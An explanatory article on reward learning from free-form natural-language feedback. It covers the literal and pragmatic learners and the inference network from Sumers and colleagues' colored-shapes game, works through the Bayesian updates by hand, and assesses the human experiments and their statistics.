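# Inferring reward functions from free-form natural-language feedback

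## What the learner has to infer, and what people's remarks tell it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent tries actions and learns to favor those that earn more reward. The reward is a number, and the reward function is the rule that assigns one to each state and action. Somebody normally has to write this rule by hand, and it is hard to make it match what people want. Alternatively, people can comment on the agent's behavior in ordinary language, and the agent can estimate the reward function from their comments.

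Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Rewards From Linguistic Feedback*, introduced the problem with the example of a household cleaning robot. Its makers can program in advance how it plugs itself into an outlet, but not where a particular owner would like it to charge. An owner who prefers the living room may say "Great job" on finding the robot there. If the robot is in the kitchen instead, the owner may point to the better choice ("You should have gone to the living room") or complain about the one the robot made ("I don't like seeing you in the kitchen"). All three remarks come from the same preference, and the robot has to infer it from whichever one it hears.

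In the general setup, a teacher knows the rewards and a learner does not. The learner starts each episode with an estimate of the rewards, in the form of a probability distribution over what they might be. It acts on that estimate and then hears a remark from the teacher, who never has to supply a number. The learner revises its estimate based on the remark and carries the result into the next episode.

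### A reward made of features

Sumers and colleagues describe the learner's world as a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions in reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a limit on the number of steps, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

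A house has far too many states for a learner to find out the reward of each one separately. The model therefore describes states and actions by features, properties that are either present (1) or absent (0), and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them:

R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a)

Here φ(s,a) is the list of ones and zeros for action a in state s, and w is the list of reward weights, one per feature. The learner has to infer the weights.

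Suppose the robot's reward depends on three features: charging in the living room, charging in the kitchen, and charging in the kitchen while the owner is there. The owner's weights for these are (6, 1, −5). Charging in the living room has the features (1, 0, 0) and earns 6. Charging in an empty kitchen has (0, 1, 0) and earns 1. Charging in the kitchen while the owner is there has (0, 1, 1) and earns 1 − 5 = −4.

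This owner has nothing against the kitchen as such. The third feature has to be in the list because a weighted sum only adds the separate contributions of "in the kitchen" and "owner present", so no weights on those two features could express a dislike of the combination alone. The choice of features therefore limits what the learner can find out, but a weight it estimates in one state applies in every other state with the same feature.

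### Why watching people is not enough

A learner could also watch behavior instead of relying on language. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behavior, assumes that it is good, and looks for a reward function that would make it so. Ng and Russell, who introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), found that many different reward functions typically make the same behavior optimal, which they called degeneracy. The function that gives zero to everything is always one of them, since under it no behavior is better than any other.

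If the owner carries the robot to the living-room charger every evening, the weights (6, 1, −5) explain this, but so do the weights (2, 1, 0), which would belong to someone who mildly prefers the living room and doesn't mind company in the kitchen. Both sets of weights lead to the same choice while the living-room outlet works. They lead to different choices if the outlet fails while the owner is cooking. If staying uncharged is worth 0, charging in the kitchen is worth −4 under the weights (6, 1, −5), so the robot should wait, but it is worth 1 under the weights (2, 1, 0), so the robot should plug itself in.

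The ambiguity is harmless if all the plausible reward functions lead to the same outcome in the application at hand, because then nobody needs to know which one is true (Skalse and Abate, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). In the broken outlet example, the plausible reward functions lead to different outcomes.

Observing more of an expert's choices helps only up to a point. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) models an expert who picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the long-run value of taking that action in that state. Because such an expert makes small mistakes more often than large ones, the frequencies of the choices reveal how far apart the actions are in value. But adding the same amount to the Q of every action in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged. To recover the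 rewards themselves, the analyst has to add an outside assumption, for instance by fixing the reward of one reference action in each state beforehand.

Ng and Russell suggested, as a rule of thumb, choosing the reward function that most sharply separates the observed behavior from worse alternatives. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, mention two further remedies, letting the agent ask the person questions and assuming that the person is deliberately teaching. Speech can also supply evidence that behavior has not. "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" shows that the third weight is probably negative, even if the owner has never had to choose between a crowded kitchen and a flat battery. It does not reveal the weight's exact value, −5.

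### Asking for one kind of evidence

Before 2021, most methods for learning from people fixed the kind of evidence in advance. In the systems TAMER and COACH, a person watches the agent and gives rewards or punishments, which the algorithm turns into a training signal. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people two segments of behavior and asked which they preferred. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng used expert demonstrations, for example of driving, and assumed a reward that is linear in known features, as the 2021 model does. Work on language mostly concerned commands, which a robot had to translate into a goal and carry out.

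*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) lists the gaps in each kind of evidence. Demonstrations constrain the rewards only along the paths the expert takes. A comparison gives little guidance on trade-offs outside the two options. Ratings rank trajectories but lose the strength of the preference, and an emergency stop marks behavior as unacceptable without showing what would have been right. Even so, the paper describes reward learning in 2026 as typically relying on a single type of feedback.

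In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) tried to unify different kinds of feedback by treating demonstrations, comparisons and even switching a robot off as choices that a person makes, often implicitly, based on the reward. This gives many kinds of behavior a single mathematical interpretation, but Baur and colleagues note that it does not by itself produce a learner that works at scale.

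Sumers and colleagues let teachers type whatever they liked, rather than asking for ratings or commands, and the learner had to learn from those remarks. Other groups had already used open-ended language, for example to correct image captions, but not to infer a speaker's general preferences. More recently, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, describe language as an emerging primary feedback channel for agents built on language models.

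### What a remark is about

If a learner accepts any remark, it must first work out what the remark is about. Sumers and colleagues took three forms of feedback from educational research on how teachers talk to students and matched each to a different part of the Markov decision process.

Evaluative feedback is praise or criticism of what the learner just did. "Great job" refers to the trajectory, the sequence of states and actions the learner has just gone through, and is useless without it. The same words count in favor of the living room or the kitchen, depending on which room the learner spent the night in. If the trajectory had five features, the learner cannot tell from "Great job" which of them the teacher liked. In the model, teachers judge actions, but Sumers and colleagues mention that a teacher might instead react to the preferences that the learner's behavior seems to imply.

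In imperative feedback, a person states what the learner should or should not have done, as in "You should have gone to the living room." The feedback refers to actions that the learner could have taken. The learner has to identify those actions from the words and then look up their features.

Descriptive feedback states which features are good or bad, so it is direct evidence about the weights, whatever the learner has just done. Sumers and colleagues classify "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" as descriptive, and take it to mean negative rewards for states in which the robot and the owner are both in the kitchen. That combination is the third feature in the example above. The word "seeing" implies that the owner is present, and a learner that only searched for the word "kitchen" would lower the second weight by mistake.

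The boundaries between these types of feedback are less firm than the definitions make them look. In *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024) give the example of a student who adds 18 and 17 and gets 25. A teacher can answer "incorrect," which is evaluative, or "You should have carried over the tens term," which is imperative. "You forgot to carry over the tens term" has almost the same content as the imperative but reads as an explanation of the error. In education, descriptive feedback includes explanations and problem-solving strategies of every sort. For inferring rewards, Sumers and colleagues narrow it to statements about what the teacher values. A remark that the kitchen door sticks would be descriptive in the wide sense but would carry no direct information about the reward weights, because it concerns how the world responds to actions.

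Some evidence suggests that information about features is useful. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) set out to extend research by Sumers and others on language feedback from a simple setting to more complex ones. They simulated six types of feedback in ten environments. Agents that learned from descriptive feedback generally did best, although demonstrations worked best in a simulated swimming task. But the "descriptions" were scores that a program computed from the true rewards of clusters of similar states and actions, so the agents did not have to interpret sentences, which is the hard part of learning from what people say.

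### Looking back and looking ahead

Imperative feedback is easy to confuse with a command, but it refers to an episode that is already over. A robot told "Go to the living room" has complied once it gets there, whereas "You should have gone to the living room" leaves it no action to perform. Sumers and colleagues call such feedback a retrospective version of a command. The learner can use it as evidence about the reward function. If the living room would have been better, the features of charging there probably have high weights.

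The difference matters when the situation changes. In Sumers and colleagues' experimental game, the learner steers a robot around a screen and collects colored shapes whose values only the teacher can see. One teacher wrote "Top left would have been better." Every level has a new set of objects, so a learner that treated the remark as an order for next time would drive to a corner that might now hold the worst of them. A learner that assigns higher value to the shapes and colors that were in the top left can look for them elsewhere. The 2022 paper by Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues includes, for contrast, a model of a listener that takes instructions literally, performing the named action if it is available and otherwise choosing at random.

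Some teachers typed only "top left." Suppose the learner had gone to the bottom right. The remark cannot be descriptive, because only shape and color determine an object's value in this game, so a corner is not a feature. The remark also doesn't refer to anything the learner did. It must therefore refer to a group of actions the learner could have taken, which makes it imperative feedback. It would be a command if the same layout were about to appear again.

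Now suppose that the learner *had* gone to the top left. The same two words might be praise for the trip, and so concern the objects the learner picked up, or they might be a comment on the whole corner, including the objects the learner left behind. The form of a remark depends on what has just happened as well as on the wording, but the classifier that Sumers and colleagues trained used only the words.

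### What speakers leave unsaid

"Pink circles," another remark of the kind that teachers sent, is easier to match to features because both words name them. But like "top left," it contains no word of approval or disapproval, so the learner can't tell from the words alone whether the teacher is for or against pink circles.

People fill such gaps all the time. The philosopher H. P. Grice used the word implicature for what a speaker means beyond what the words state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party, she answers that she has to work, and he understands that she isn't going. Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) traces such inferences to the assumption that speakers cooperate. Cooperating includes giving as much information as the exchange requires and no more (the maxim of quantity) and being relevant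 (the maxim of relation).

Sumers and colleagues turned the two maxims into rules of thumb for the pragmatic learner, one of their three learners. The rule based on quantity is that speakers leave out words the learner can supply, so a teacher types "pink circles" instead of "pink circles are good." The rule based on relation is that teachers mention the features that matter, so unmentioned features probably matter less.

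Both steps are guesses. Grice himself called the "no more than required" half of the quantity maxim disputable, partly because relevance might already cover it. Neither maxim determines whether the feature a teacher mentions has positive or negative reward. A teacher who has just watched the learner collect many worthless pink circles could type "pink circles" to point out the mistake. The case for a positive reading is that teachers in the game usually meant it that way, which may not hold for other teachers or games.

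Sorting a remark into one of the three forms is therefore a separate step from working out what the speaker left unsaid, and a learner can get one right and the other wrong. An owner who trips over the robot in the kitchen may say "Great job" sarcastically. A learner that correctly sorts the remark as evaluative and about the trajectory, but takes the praise literally, will raise the weights it ought to lower. With "top left", a learner may make the opposite error. It may guess rightly that the teacher approves of something, but mistake the remark for praise of its own route and credit the wrong objects.

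## Turning a remark into a reward estimate

Sumers and colleagues reduce each remark to a number for how positive it is (the sentiment, ζ) and a vector for what it is about (the target features, f). In this form, the learner can treat the remark as a noisy measurement of the reward weights:

ζ ~ N(f·w, σ²)

In this model, the sentiment ζ follows a normal distribution centered on f·w, the total weight of the features the teacher is talking about, with variance σ². People are assumed to sound pleased about features they like and displeased about features they dislike, with some noise. The learner infers the weights from the sentiment using Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical method. Most of the difficulty is in extracting ζ and f from the words.

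In the experimental game, w contains nine weights, one for each combination of three colors and three shapes. Objects earn between −10 and 10 points. Color determines the sign of an object's value and shape determines its magnitude, but each combination covers a small range of values. Under one of the reward functions, all objects worth 1 to 3 points look like pink triangles and those worth 8 to 10 look like pink squares. Even a perfect learner could therefore predict an object's value only to within a point or so.

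### From words to sentiment and features

The literal learner first splits each message at exclamation marks, periods, commas and semicolons and treats each piece as a separate utterance, because teachers often combined praise and description in one message.

Next it scores the sentiment of each piece with VADER, a program designed for social media posts. To build it, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) collected ten ratings for each of more than 9,000 words, emoticons and abbreviations, shown out of context, on a scale from −4 to +4. They kept the roughly 7,500 whose average rating was not zero and whose ratings did not vary too widely. "Good" has a rating of 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

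VADER adds up the ratings of the words in a text after adjusting them for nearby words. In *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, Hutto, Klein and colleagues multiply a word's rating by −0.74 if a negation such as "not" comes shortly before it. They then scale the sum s to between −1 and 1 with the formula s/√(s² + 15). The literal learner multiplies the result by 30. In "Not a good move," the rating of "good" becomes 1.9 × −0.74 = −1.41. The formula turns this into −0.34, and multiplying by 30 gives −10, the value Sumers and colleagues list for this remark.

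Adding up ratings works badly when an utterance contains two opinions. If a teacher types "blue squares good yellow circles horrible", the ratings sum to −0.6 and the sentiment is −4.6. The learner applies this mildly negative sentiment to both kinds of object, an error that a comma after "good" would have prevented.

The learner then classifies the utterance as evaluative, imperative or descriptive. Sumers and colleagues labeled 685 utterances from pilot experiments and trained a logistic regression classifier on the single words and word pairs in them. Its weighted F1 score was .86 out of 1. Because this score gives more weight to common forms, it is a poor measure of how well the classifier recognizes a rare one.

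The form determines how the learner builds f:

- For evaluative feedback, it counts the objects of each kind that it collected in the episode.
- For imperative feedback, it searches the text for the name of a corner and counts all the objects there.
- For descriptive feedback, it searches for names of colors and shapes, including synonyms such as "magenta" and "violet," and marks the matching features with a 1.

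A classification error therefore assigns the sentiment to the wrong features. If the classifier mislabels "The light-blue squares are high valued" as praise of the learner's behavior, the positive sentiment goes to whatever the learner has just collected, which might be yellow circles.

Finally, the learner divides f by its total so that the entries sum to 1. Sumers and colleagues do this to give all three forms equal weight. It also makes ζ measure the average value of the objects in question rather than their total, so "Good job" has the same force after one object as after five.

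### Three updates by hand

Before any feedback, the learner's estimate of each weight has mean 0 and variance 25. The standard deviation is therefore 5, which gives each weight about a 95% chance of lying between −10 and 10, the range that players had seen in practice levels. The learner keeps its nine means in a vector μ and their variances and covariances in a matrix Σ. After each utterance, it changes the means as follows:

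new μ = μ + Σf(ζ − f·μ)/(f·Σf + σ²)

The term ζ − f·μ is the surprise, the sentiment the learner heard minus the sentiment it expected. The vector Σf divides the correction among the weights, giving more to features that are prominent in the remark and whose weights are still uncertain. The denominator is the variance the learner expected in the sentiment, including the noise σ², which Sumers and colleagues set to 1/2. Each update below starts from the initial estimate.

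"The light-blue squares are high valued" has a sentiment of +13 and concerns one feature, so f has a single 1. The weight of light-blue squares moves from 0 to 25 × 13/(25 + 0.5) = 12.7, and its variance drops from 25 to 0.49. The other eight weights don't change. This one remark nearly determines the weight because the learner assumes a noise variance of only 0.5.

"I think Yellow is bad" (−16) mentions a color but no shape. If the learner reads it as a statement about all three yellow shapes, f has three entries of 1/3, and f·Σf is 25/3, or 8.33. Each yellow weight moves by 8.33 × (−16)/(8.33 + 0.5) = −15.1. The learner is now nearly certain about the average of the three weights. But the teacher could make the same remark while strongly disliking one yellow shape and barely minding another, so the learner has learned nothing about the differences between the weights. The variance of the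 difference between yellow squares and yellow circles is still 50.

Now suppose the learner has collected three blue squares and one pink triangle and hears "Keep it up excellent" (+17). The entries of f are 3/4 for blue squares and 1/4 for pink triangles, so f·Σf is 15.6. The weight of blue squares rises to 18.75 × 17/16.1 = 19.8 and that of pink triangles to 6.25 × 17/16.1 = 6.6. The triangle's weight rises because the learner collected one, although it may have lost the learner points and the teacher may have been happy about the squares. If the learner had used the raw counts 3 and 1 instead of dividing by the total, the two weights would have been only 5.1 and 1.7, and praise would have moved the estimates much less than a description does.

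Later remarks can correct this kind of error. Suppose that in the next episode the literal learner collects only pink triangles and hears "Not a good move" (−10). The weight of pink triangles falls from 6.6 to −9.6. The weight of blue squares rises from 19.8 to 25.0, although the teacher has said nothing new about the squares. This happens because the covariances in Σ link the two weights through the earlier praise, so if the triangles account for less of that praise, the squares must account for more.

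Imperative feedback has a similar credit-assignment problem, and the learner did not choose the objects that receive credit. Suppose the top left corner holds two blue squares, one pink circle and two yellow triangles, and the teacher says "Top left would have been better" (+17). From the initial estimate, blue squares and yellow triangles rise to 17.9 and pink circles to 8.9. The teacher may have meant that the learner should have gone there for the squares and left the triangles. But the learner credits every object in the corner, so it cannot distinguish the value of squares from that of triangles without another remark.

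### Why the weights can be too large

Several of these estimates exceed 10, the most that any object is worth. The sentiment score reflects how strongly someone spoke and has no natural conversion into points. Sumers and colleagues chose the factor of 30 by grid search, trying a range of values and keeping the one that worked best.

Overshooting is often harmless because the learner uses the weights only to compare trajectories. In each level, it has time to reach just one corner and collect between one and five objects there. This gives 124 possible trajectories, and the learner picks the one with the highest total weight. Doubling all the weights doesn't change which one it picks. Once the learner has chosen a corner, only the signs of the weights matter, since it should collect every object with a positive weight and leave the others.

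Overshooting causes mistakes when it is uneven. Suppose blue squares are worth 9 points and blue triangles 2. The teacher calls the squares "high valued," and the learner estimates their weight at 12.7. Later the learner collects only blue triangles. The teacher writes "Keep it up excellent" to encourage it, and the learner estimates the triangles' weight at 16.7. It will then prefer a triangle to a square. The absolute scale would also matter if the learner had to weigh rewards against a known penalty in points, such as one for fuel used on the trip.

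Before each episode, the learner draws one set of weights at random from its current distribution and acts as if they were correct, rather than relying on the means alone. After the remark about light-blue squares, nearly all draws for the corresponding weight fall between 11 and 14, while draws for the other eight still range widely around 0. The learner therefore seeks out blue squares but also tries objects it knows nothing about, which gives the teacher something new to comment on.

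Because the assumed noise is so small, the estimate for a feature is roughly a running average of the sentiment in remarks about it. A remark with no word that VADER lists has a sentiment of 0, and the formula treats that 0 as a measurement. Suppose a teacher says "The light-blue squares are high valued" and in the next episode types "blue squares" as a reminder. The literal learner averages 13 and 0, so its estimate drops from 12.7 to 6.4, even though the teacher meant to recommend the squares.

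### Rules for what teachers leave out

If VADER finds no sentiment in an utterance, the pragmatic learner assumes a sentiment of +15. The reminder "blue squares" then raises the estimate from 12.7 to 13.9 instead of halving it. The learner also treats "top left" on its own as a recommendation.

The default gives the wrong estimate when "pink circles" is a complaint about objects worth −9 each. Starting from the initial estimate, the literal learner would keep the weight at 0, while the pragmatic learner raises it to 14.7 and will look for more pink circles. Even the blunt correction "Pink circles are horrible" lowers the weight only to −0.6, because the learner averages its sentiment of about −16 with the earlier +15. The learner needs further complaints before it reliably avoids the circles.

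The other change quantifies the assumption that unmentioned features matter less. After each ordinary update, the pragmatic learner performs a second one, with a sentiment of −30, on all the features the first left out. Sumers and colleagues found this value by grid search as well.

The paper does not specify whether the learner divides this extra feature vector by its total, as it does with the others. After a remark about blue squares alone, eight features remain. If the learner divides the vector, each entry is 1/8, the −30 applies to the average of the eight weights, and each weight falls by about 26. If it does not, each entry is 1, the −30 applies to the sum of the weights, and each weight falls by only 3.7.

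The smaller drop is the more plausible reading. Sumers and colleagues describe the rule as "gradually decaying" the unmentioned weights, and a fall of 26 after a single remark is not gradual. The larger drop would also make the learner prefer the yellow objects that the teacher had just criticized, because after "I think Yellow is bad," the yellow weights would be at −15.1 and the six others at about −27. With the smaller drop, which omits the division, the six others fall to −5.0 and yellow remains the worst color.

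Even on the milder reading, the rule fits criticism badly. Someone who singles out yellow as bad usually implies that the other colors are better, but the learner lowers its estimates for those as well. Praise can also lower the estimates for objects that weren't around. When the learner receives "Keep it up excellent" after collecting blue squares and a pink triangle, its estimate for each of the seven other kinds falls by 4.3, whether or not there were any in that corner.

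After the remark about light-blue squares, the learner has about a 21% chance of giving an unmentioned kind of object a positive weight in its next random draw, compared with 50% for the literal learner. It therefore wastes less of a short game on unknown objects, but it may take longer to discover a valuable kind that the teacher hasn't mentioned.

### Learning the interpretation from examples

Sumers and colleagues also built a learner without any rules for sentiment or the three forms of feedback. This inference network is a small neural network that predicts the nine weights directly from an utterance and a trajectory. It represents each word as a list of 30 numbers (an embedding), learned during training, and averages these lists over the utterance. It then joins the average to the counts of the objects that the learner collected and passes the result through one hidden layer of 128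 units.

Averaging the words throws away their order. "Blue squares good, yellow circles bad" and "blue circles bad, yellow squares good" contain the same six words, so the network must produce the same output for both. Sumers and colleagues attribute one of the network's failures, on negative descriptions, to this representation.

The training data came from games between human teachers and human learners. Since people improved as they played, most episodes had positive scores, and a network trained on all of them could have learned to rate whatever the learner collected as good. Sumers and colleagues therefore discarded positive-scoring episodes until there were as many positive as negative ones. This left 388 episodes from 98 teachers and reduced the average score from 8.53 to 1.09.

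Sumers and colleagues then expanded the data by swapping reward functions. An episode in which a teacher praises blue squares can become one in which the teacher praises pink circles, as long as the words, the collected objects and the true weights all change together. There are 36 ways to assign the colors and shapes to values, so the 388 episodes yield nearly 14,000 versions. Swapping also prevents the network from learning that one particular color is always good. They trained the network to minimize the squared difference between its predictions and the true weights, then tested it on teachers and reward functions that they had kept out of the training data.

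Color determines the sign of the reward in all 36 functions, so a remark in favor of blue squares is also evidence that blue triangles have positive value. The network could learn this pattern from training on whole reward functions. The literal learner cannot represent it because it starts with nine unrelated weights, so it leaves the blue triangles at 0 after the same remark.

But the network handles a series of remarks more crudely. It predicts all nine weights after every utterance, and the learner averages these predictions feature by feature, with the same assumed noise of 1/2. If the network predicts 9 for blue squares after one remark and 0 after each of the next nine, which are about other things, the final estimate is 0.9. The learner also keeps no covariances, so it can't later reassign to blue squares the credit it had split between them and a pink triangle.

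The approaches also differ in what it takes to build them. The literal learner needs little data from the game, mainly the 685 labeled utterances, because it gets its sentiment scores from VADER. But its builders have to write the synonym lists, the search patterns for corners and the rule for each form of feedback. For a learner used in a house, the patterns would have to cover phrases like "over by the sofa," and Sumers and colleagues describe linking words to actions in complex settings as an open research problem. The pragmatic learner needs all of this plus its two assumptions about how teachers talk, which builders would have to check again for a new group of users.

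The network learns to interpret remarks from examples instead of rules, but some manual work remains. It still receives object counts based on the same nine features, and exchanging the reward functions required lists of synonyms. Most importantly, training requires episodes with known true weights. In the game, the experimenters knew the weights because they had assigned them. Sumers and colleagues compare the training to preparing a cleaning robot at the factory so that it can later adapt to its owner. The manufacturer cannot look up real owners' weights, so it would have to assign preferences to test users and rely on future owners expressing theirs in a similar way.

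## Testing the learners with human teachers

Sumers and colleagues had people play the colored-shapes game in pairs to collect teachers' remarks, and later used the same game to test the three artificial learners. On each level, the learner has eight seconds to steer the robot with the arrow keys and collect objects whose values only the teacher can see. The teacher then has unlimited time to type whatever seems useful before the next level begins.

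Each pair played a practice level and then ten scored levels, each with a new set of 20 objects, five in each corner. On a given level, every pair faced the same 124 possible choices and the same point values. But the colors and shapes of the objects depended on which of the 36 reward functions the teacher had received, so blue could be good for one teacher and bad for another.

Both players earned $1.50. They also received the same bonus of up to $1, which rose with the learner's score and so gave both the teacher and the learner a reason to make the feedback useful.

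### How people taught each other

For the first study, Sumers and colleagues recruited 208 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and formed 104 pairs. The researchers sorted the teachers' messages with the classifier they had built for the literal learner. Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of episodes, descriptive feedback in 34% and imperative feedback in 6%. These figures add up to more than 100% because a teacher could praise and explain in the same episode. They are estimates, since the classifier makes mistakes, and the figure for imperatives is probably the least reliable because imperatives were rare.

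Teachers relied more on description at first and moved toward evaluation as their learners improved. On level 6, where the learners scored poorly, teachers shifted back toward description. This suggests that they were responding to the learner's performance and not simply running out of things to explain. Educational researchers call this adjustment scaffolding. It also suits the learner, because a description can point to objects it has never tried, while praise such as "Good job" is informative only after it has done something worth repeating.

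Sumers and colleagues think imperatives were rare because spelling out the best route is harder than saying which features are desirable. A teacher who wants the learner to take two of the five objects in the top left has to identify both, whereas "Pink squares are good" takes four words.

Some pairs did badly. Some learners ignored their teachers' messages, and their teachers expressed frustration as a result. Some teachers misunderstood the task or sent irrelevant messages. Sumers and colleagues kept these games in the data as examples of how people naturally write in this setting.

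### Live teachers and replayed games

For the second study, Sumers and colleagues recruited 148 new participants on another platform, Prolific. Of these, 46 taught the literal learner, 47 the pragmatic learner and 55 the inference network. The researchers also ran all three artificial learners on recordings from the first study. In a replayed game, the artificial learner receives a remark that a teacher wrote to a human learner, along with the route that the human took, so the teacher can't respond to the artificial learner's own mistakes.

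The table gives each learner's normalized score (its percentage of the highest possible score), averaged over ten episodes. The last column comes from a separate test with remarks from many teachers.

| Learner | Live teacher | Replayed games | Remarks from many teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 | 30.6 | 40.5 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 38.2 | 52.5 |
| Inference network | 35.0 | 25.3 | 47.6 |
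| Human | 44.3 | – | – |

To test whether the differences were due to chance, Sumers and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted the score from the episode number, the learner, and whether the game was live or replayed. The regression accounted for correlation among the ten scores from each teacher. The pragmatic learner beat the literal learner by an estimated 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). The interval excludes zero, so the two rules about what teachers leave unsaid very likely helped.

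The network scored an estimated 3.8 points below the literal learner, but the interval runs from 11.8 points below to 4.3 points above, so the data do not show which was better. It scored an estimated 11.5 points below the pragmatic learner, with an interval from 3.7 to 19.4 points below.

These estimates pool live and replayed games. The regression fits a single gap between each pair of learners for both settings, although the averages suggest that some gaps differed. The network was 0.3 points ahead of the literal learner with live teachers but 5.3 points behind in replayed games. It trailed the pragmatic learner by 7.8 points live and 12.9 in replay. The pooled figures therefore make the network look worse than it was with live teachers. The pragmatic learner's lead over the literal learner was similar in both settings (8.1 points live and 7.6 in replay), which makes it the study's most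 secure result.

In a preprint abstract, Sumers and colleagues reported that the literal and pragmatic learners both had statistically significant gains over the network. The regression showed a significant gain for the two learners combined, but not for the literal learner alone. The published abstract says only that the network approaches the literal learner's performance.

All three learners scored 4 to 10 points higher with live teachers than in replay. In the regression, the advantage of live teaching grew over the episodes (p = .02), while the separate term for live teaching was close to zero. That would make sense if the separate term describes the start of the game, before any learner has received any feedback. Sumers and colleagues attribute the growing advantage to teachers responding to what the learner does. This is plausible, but the live teachers came from Prolific and the recorded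 ones from Mechanical Turk, so clearer writing by the Prolific teachers could have produced some of the same effect.

### What the learners could and could not use

Scores rose strongly over the ten levels, but rising scores alone don't measure learning precisely because some levels are harder than others, as level 6 showed. To avoid this problem, Sumers and colleagues ran a further test in which the learner played the same 100 new levels after every remark. They drew the remarks at random from all the human conversations, each with the route it referred to.

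All three learners did better on this mixture than on replayed conversations with single teachers, and the network improved the most, from 25.3 to 47.6. Sumers and colleagues suggest that the network is vulnerable to the habits of individual teachers. If a teacher keeps using a phrase that the network misreads, each repetition adds the same error to the average. With a mixture of teachers, that error is averaged with many remarks that the network understands. Random sampling also breaks up the usual order of a conversation, in which later remarks are mostly praise, so the learner may have received more varied evidence.

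The network beat the literal learner by 7 points on mixed remarks, but the two tied when each had a live teacher. Sumers and colleagues conclude that such learners need to be tested in realistic interaction. A household robot would normally hear from only one or two people, so the live result is more relevant to it.

They then repeated the test with one form of feedback at a time. The pragmatic learner scored 58.2 from descriptive feedback alone, 50.4 from evaluative and 31.7 from imperative. The literal learner scored 40.6, 38.7 and 16.7. The added rules helped with every form, and most with descriptions, where teachers often didn't state their approval. Both learners scored lowest with imperatives, probably because they credit every object in the corner.

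The network scored 54.3 from evaluative feedback, more than the pragmatic learner, and 53.2 from descriptive feedback. Oddly, both scores are higher than its score on the full mixture, and Sumers and colleagues do not explain why. They also examined its predictions for individual remarks and found that it had learned, without an explicit rule, to apply praise and criticism to the objects collected and to apply color and shape names directly to the matching features. But it mishandled negative descriptions, such as a remark that a certain color is bad. These were rare in the training data, and they expect that more data would help. In a home, such remarks could be important even if they are rare, because people may use them to say what a robot must avoid.

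### Was the pragmatic learner close to human?

In the published abstract, Sumers and colleagues write that the pragmatic learner "nears human performance." Its live score was 42.8, and human learners averaged 44.3. Sumers and colleagues did not test this difference statistically, because their regression covered only the three artificial learners. The interval for the difference between the pragmatic and literal learners extends about five points on either side of the estimate. If the 1.5-point gap between the human and pragmatic learners is similarly uncertain, the human learners may have been several points better or slightly worse.

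Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, recommend that researchers who compare people with algorithms give both the same trials and avoid giving either an unfair advantage. The 2021 studies meet the first condition because human and artificial learners played the same ten levels. On the second, the learners' conditions differed in several ways, some favoring the humans and others the artificial learners.

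Human learners had more information than the artificial ones. Both players saw the score after each level, so a learner who had collected a single blue triangle could read its value off the screen without the teacher's help. The artificial learners updated their estimates only from the teacher's words and the route. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and say they showed the score to keep people involved. If the score had been hidden, human learners might have done worse, and the pragmatic learner might have matched or beaten them.

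However, the artificial learners picked one of the 124 selections directly, while people had to steer to the objects. A person who knew exactly which objects to collect could still run out of time or hit a bad one on the way. The human average also includes learners who ignored their teachers. Both factors lower the human score for reasons unrelated to understanding language.

The recruitment platforms probably gave the artificial learners an advantage too. In *Comparing attentional disengagement between Prolific and MTurk samples*, Albert and Smilek (2023) asked 80 people from each platform to remember where shapes had appeared in a grid, and the Mechanical Turk participants were less engaged than those on Prolific. The gap narrowed but did not close in a second experiment with stricter entry requirements and higher pay on Mechanical Turk. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality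 in online human-subjects research*, found that people on Prolific were more likely to follow instructions and give meaningful answers, both of which matter in a teacher. In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, Prolific participants gave the most attentive and reliable responses.

These comparisons are more recent than the 2021 paper, and Albert and Smilek mention another study that found no significant difference on a short attention task. The comparisons make it likely that the artificial learners had better teachers than the human learners, but they can't show how many points this added to their scores. A cleaner experiment would recruit everyone from one platform, assign teachers at random to human or artificial learners, and hide the score from all learners.

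Even an exact tie would not mean that the pragmatic learner understood remarks as people do. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, distinguish "human-level" systems, which match people's scores, from "human-like" ones, which also share their errors and uncertainties. Griffiths co-wrote both this paper and the 2021 one. The normalized score measures only the level of performance, so the pragmatic learner can score well on average and still mistake the complaint "pink circles" for a recommendation.

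The evidence supports only the claim that the pragmatic learner's average score in this game was close to that of ordinary online participants, who earned less than half of the available points.

### How far the results carry

Sumers and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They chose shapes and colors that are easy to name, so handwritten lists of synonyms were enough. All the imperative feedback referred to clusters of objects, which made it easier to match to actions than it would be in a complex setting. They also note that each level amounts to a single choice among 124 options. The robot's choice on one level does not affect the next, so the experiments did not test whether a learner can use its estimated rewards to plan over many steps.

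For future work, they proposed replacing the pragmatic learner's rules of thumb with reasoning about the teacher's mind, and giving the network a stronger language model. Both *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) and *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) explore reasoning about the speaker.

All three learners started with the right nine features, so the experiments did not test how they handle a preference that depends on another feature, such as the distance between two objects.

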